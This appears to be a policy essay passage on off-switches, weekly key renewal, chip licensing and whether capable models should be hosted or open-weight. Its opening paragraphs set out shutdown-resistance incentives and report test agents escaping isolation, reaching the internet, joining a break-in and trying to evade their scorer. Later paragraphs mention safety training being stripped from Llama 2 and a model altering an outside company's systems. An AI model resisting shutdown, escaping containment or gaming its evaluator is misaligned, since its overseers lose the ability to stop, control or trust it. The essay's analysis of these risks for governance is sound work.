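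In theory, an agent has a reason to stay on for almost any goal, because it cannot finish its task once someone switches it off. Penalising disobedience does not fully solve this. Suppose a designer gives an agent 10 points for a task and takes away 100 for ignoring an order to stop. The agent scores better by obeying until it meets a task worth more than 100 points. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty is enough, so the designer has to rank the order to stop above every other goal. Even then, the systems around the agent must be able to cope when it stops. He also cites work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that useful qualities such as patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to interfere with its own off switch.

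The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made the worry more concrete. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and had tried to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and reached the open internet, and 700 of them took part in the break-in. They also tried to evade the program scoring them. An agent that can defeat barriers meant to contain it may also be able to refuse an order to stop, though the two are different.

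The incident also suggests that an agent can be stopped without its obedience. By the time OpenAI traced the agents to its own test, which took four days, Hugging Face had already stopped them. It could do so because it controlled the systems they had entered. Similarly, a model vendor can stop answering an agent's requests, and an email provider can close the agent's account, whether or not the agent obeys.

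Tethering works only while someone outside the agent controls something it needs. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs the vendor's servers, so it is still fairly close to a tethered product. If it runs on a downloaded model, the vendor cannot cut it off, and its owner may not notice that it has copied itself to another machine. The history of devices is least useful for predicting what happens with a highly capable agent on a downloaded model, because no device has been both as independent and as able to resist control.

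### A model that needs renewing every week

Users who download a model still partly depend on its vendor. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that the vendor may stop publishing new versions or release them on stricter terms, leaving an organisation that builds on its models at a "dead end". This dependence gives the vendor only weak control, because it cannot stop users from running the model they already have.

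Suppose a vendor gained much stronger control over its model by sending customers an encrypted copy whose key expired after seven days. If the vendor stopped renewing keys, every copy would stop working within a week.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes encrypting a model's weights with a separate key for each device. It also explains how the vendor could distribute small corrections. An update that changed 2–5% of the weights would need 95–98% less data than sending the whole model again, so it would be practical to send a repair with each weekly key.

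The arrangement could still fail without anyone breaking the encryption. The vendor would learn from a renewal request that a copy was in use, but not what the customer was doing with it. A fraudster's request would look the same as a clinic's, so the vendor would renew both. The vendor might also be reluctant to cut off customers who paid well, or might go out of business, as the maker of the Moxie robot did. A hospital that relied on the model would then have at most a week to replace it.

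A machine that handled 1,000 requests an hour could also get through 168,000 in the week before its key expired. Proposals for licensing AI chips avoid this problem by measuring work instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one scheme in which a licence would unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator obtained another licence. A similar limit on a model would restrict heavy users much sooner than light ones, though it would not distinguish a harmful task from a harmless one.

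Someone also has to decide who receives a renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or an international body control chip licences, which would serve as a "pause button" for large AI projects. The licence could arrive on a physical device, so a chip would not need an internet connection. This would remove the vendor's commercial motive from the decision, but customers would have to trust the regulator instead.

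The most serious weakness is that the product, like any with an activation check, could work without its vendor once someone removed the lock, and one leaked copy would be enough to supply everyone. Even if the lock held, it might be of little use, because customers who disliked the weekly check could choose an open-weight model only a few months behind.

Suppose that honest customers running a faulty version would cause 60 units of harm, and that a few hostile customers would cause another 40. If every honest customer renews each week and every hostile one escapes the requirement, renewal removes the 60 units, and the remaining-harm formula gives 40. Weekly renewal would therefore work well for recalling a faulty product, but it would do little to stop people determined to misuse it.

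### Two conclusions for policy

People who accept most of this argument can still disagree about who should hold the most capable models. Some conclude that vendors should keep them on their own servers, because a vendor that publishes the weights loses every means of correcting a mistake. Others worry more about the power this would give to a few companies and the governments that can command them.

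Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for hosting. They would let anyone download models meant for learning, ask researchers and businesses to register for more capable ones, and offer the most capable only to vetted organisations. They would assess each model on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest of these four results would determine its tier. Even a teaching model would therefore face the strictest rules if it could act alone for long periods.

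Toh and Jain's main reason for restricting the best models is that safety tests cover only the version a vendor releases. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs, producing a version the vendor had never tested. Toh and Jain concede that restricting the best models concentrates ability among fewer people, that weights sometimes leak, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway. They expect their scheme to make such releases rarer but not end them.

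MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would legally ban open-weight models that failed a government safety review. The US government's voluntary reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. He considers this a mistake and argues that publishing a model is no reason to test it less. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

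Critics reply that after a ban only criminals would have the banned models. MacCarthy answers that most people download weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach those companies. He admits that the law cannot easily reach foreign companies, and he hopes for cooperation with China. A ban, like removal from a hosting site, would probably deter casual users more than determined ones, so a review would be far more useful before a model is published than after.

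The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the opposite case. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about depending on American AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for more European independence in digital technology. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quoted Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, as saying that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Americans also lost the models, but on the order of their own government rather than a foreign one.

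Large American businesses also depend on few vendors. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three companies account for about 88% of the hosted AI these businesses use in their products and operations. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if those customers switched. Dependence on so few vendors is still a reasonable concern, because a fault at one of the three, or a government order to it, could disrupt many businesses at once.

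The remaining-harm formula counts only the harm that users do. A vendor or a government can also do harm through its control of a product, as SpaceX did when it restricted the Ukrainian army's service without warning. A full comparison would include that harm, which would grow as more people came to depend on the same vendor. Tighter control could therefore reduce misuse by customers and still leave the world less safe.

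Open weights protect users from a sudden shutdown, but they do not end all dependence on vendors. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few open-weight models, one flaw can spread to all of them. Businesses that switched from three hosted services to three downloaded models could still share the same faults.

Özcan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which vendors would give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. A European government could then run such a model in its own data centre, where neither the vendor nor the US government could switch it off. However, each additional data centre holding the weights would be another place they could leak from.

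How much control a vendor should keep over a model depends on what the model can do. If it mainly summarises documents, a shutdown from abroad is probably a greater danger than an altered copy. If it can break into hospitals' computers, a public copy could do more harm than a shutdown, and there is a strong case for keeping the model on a few controlled servers. That case weakens once a rival publishes a model that can do the same.
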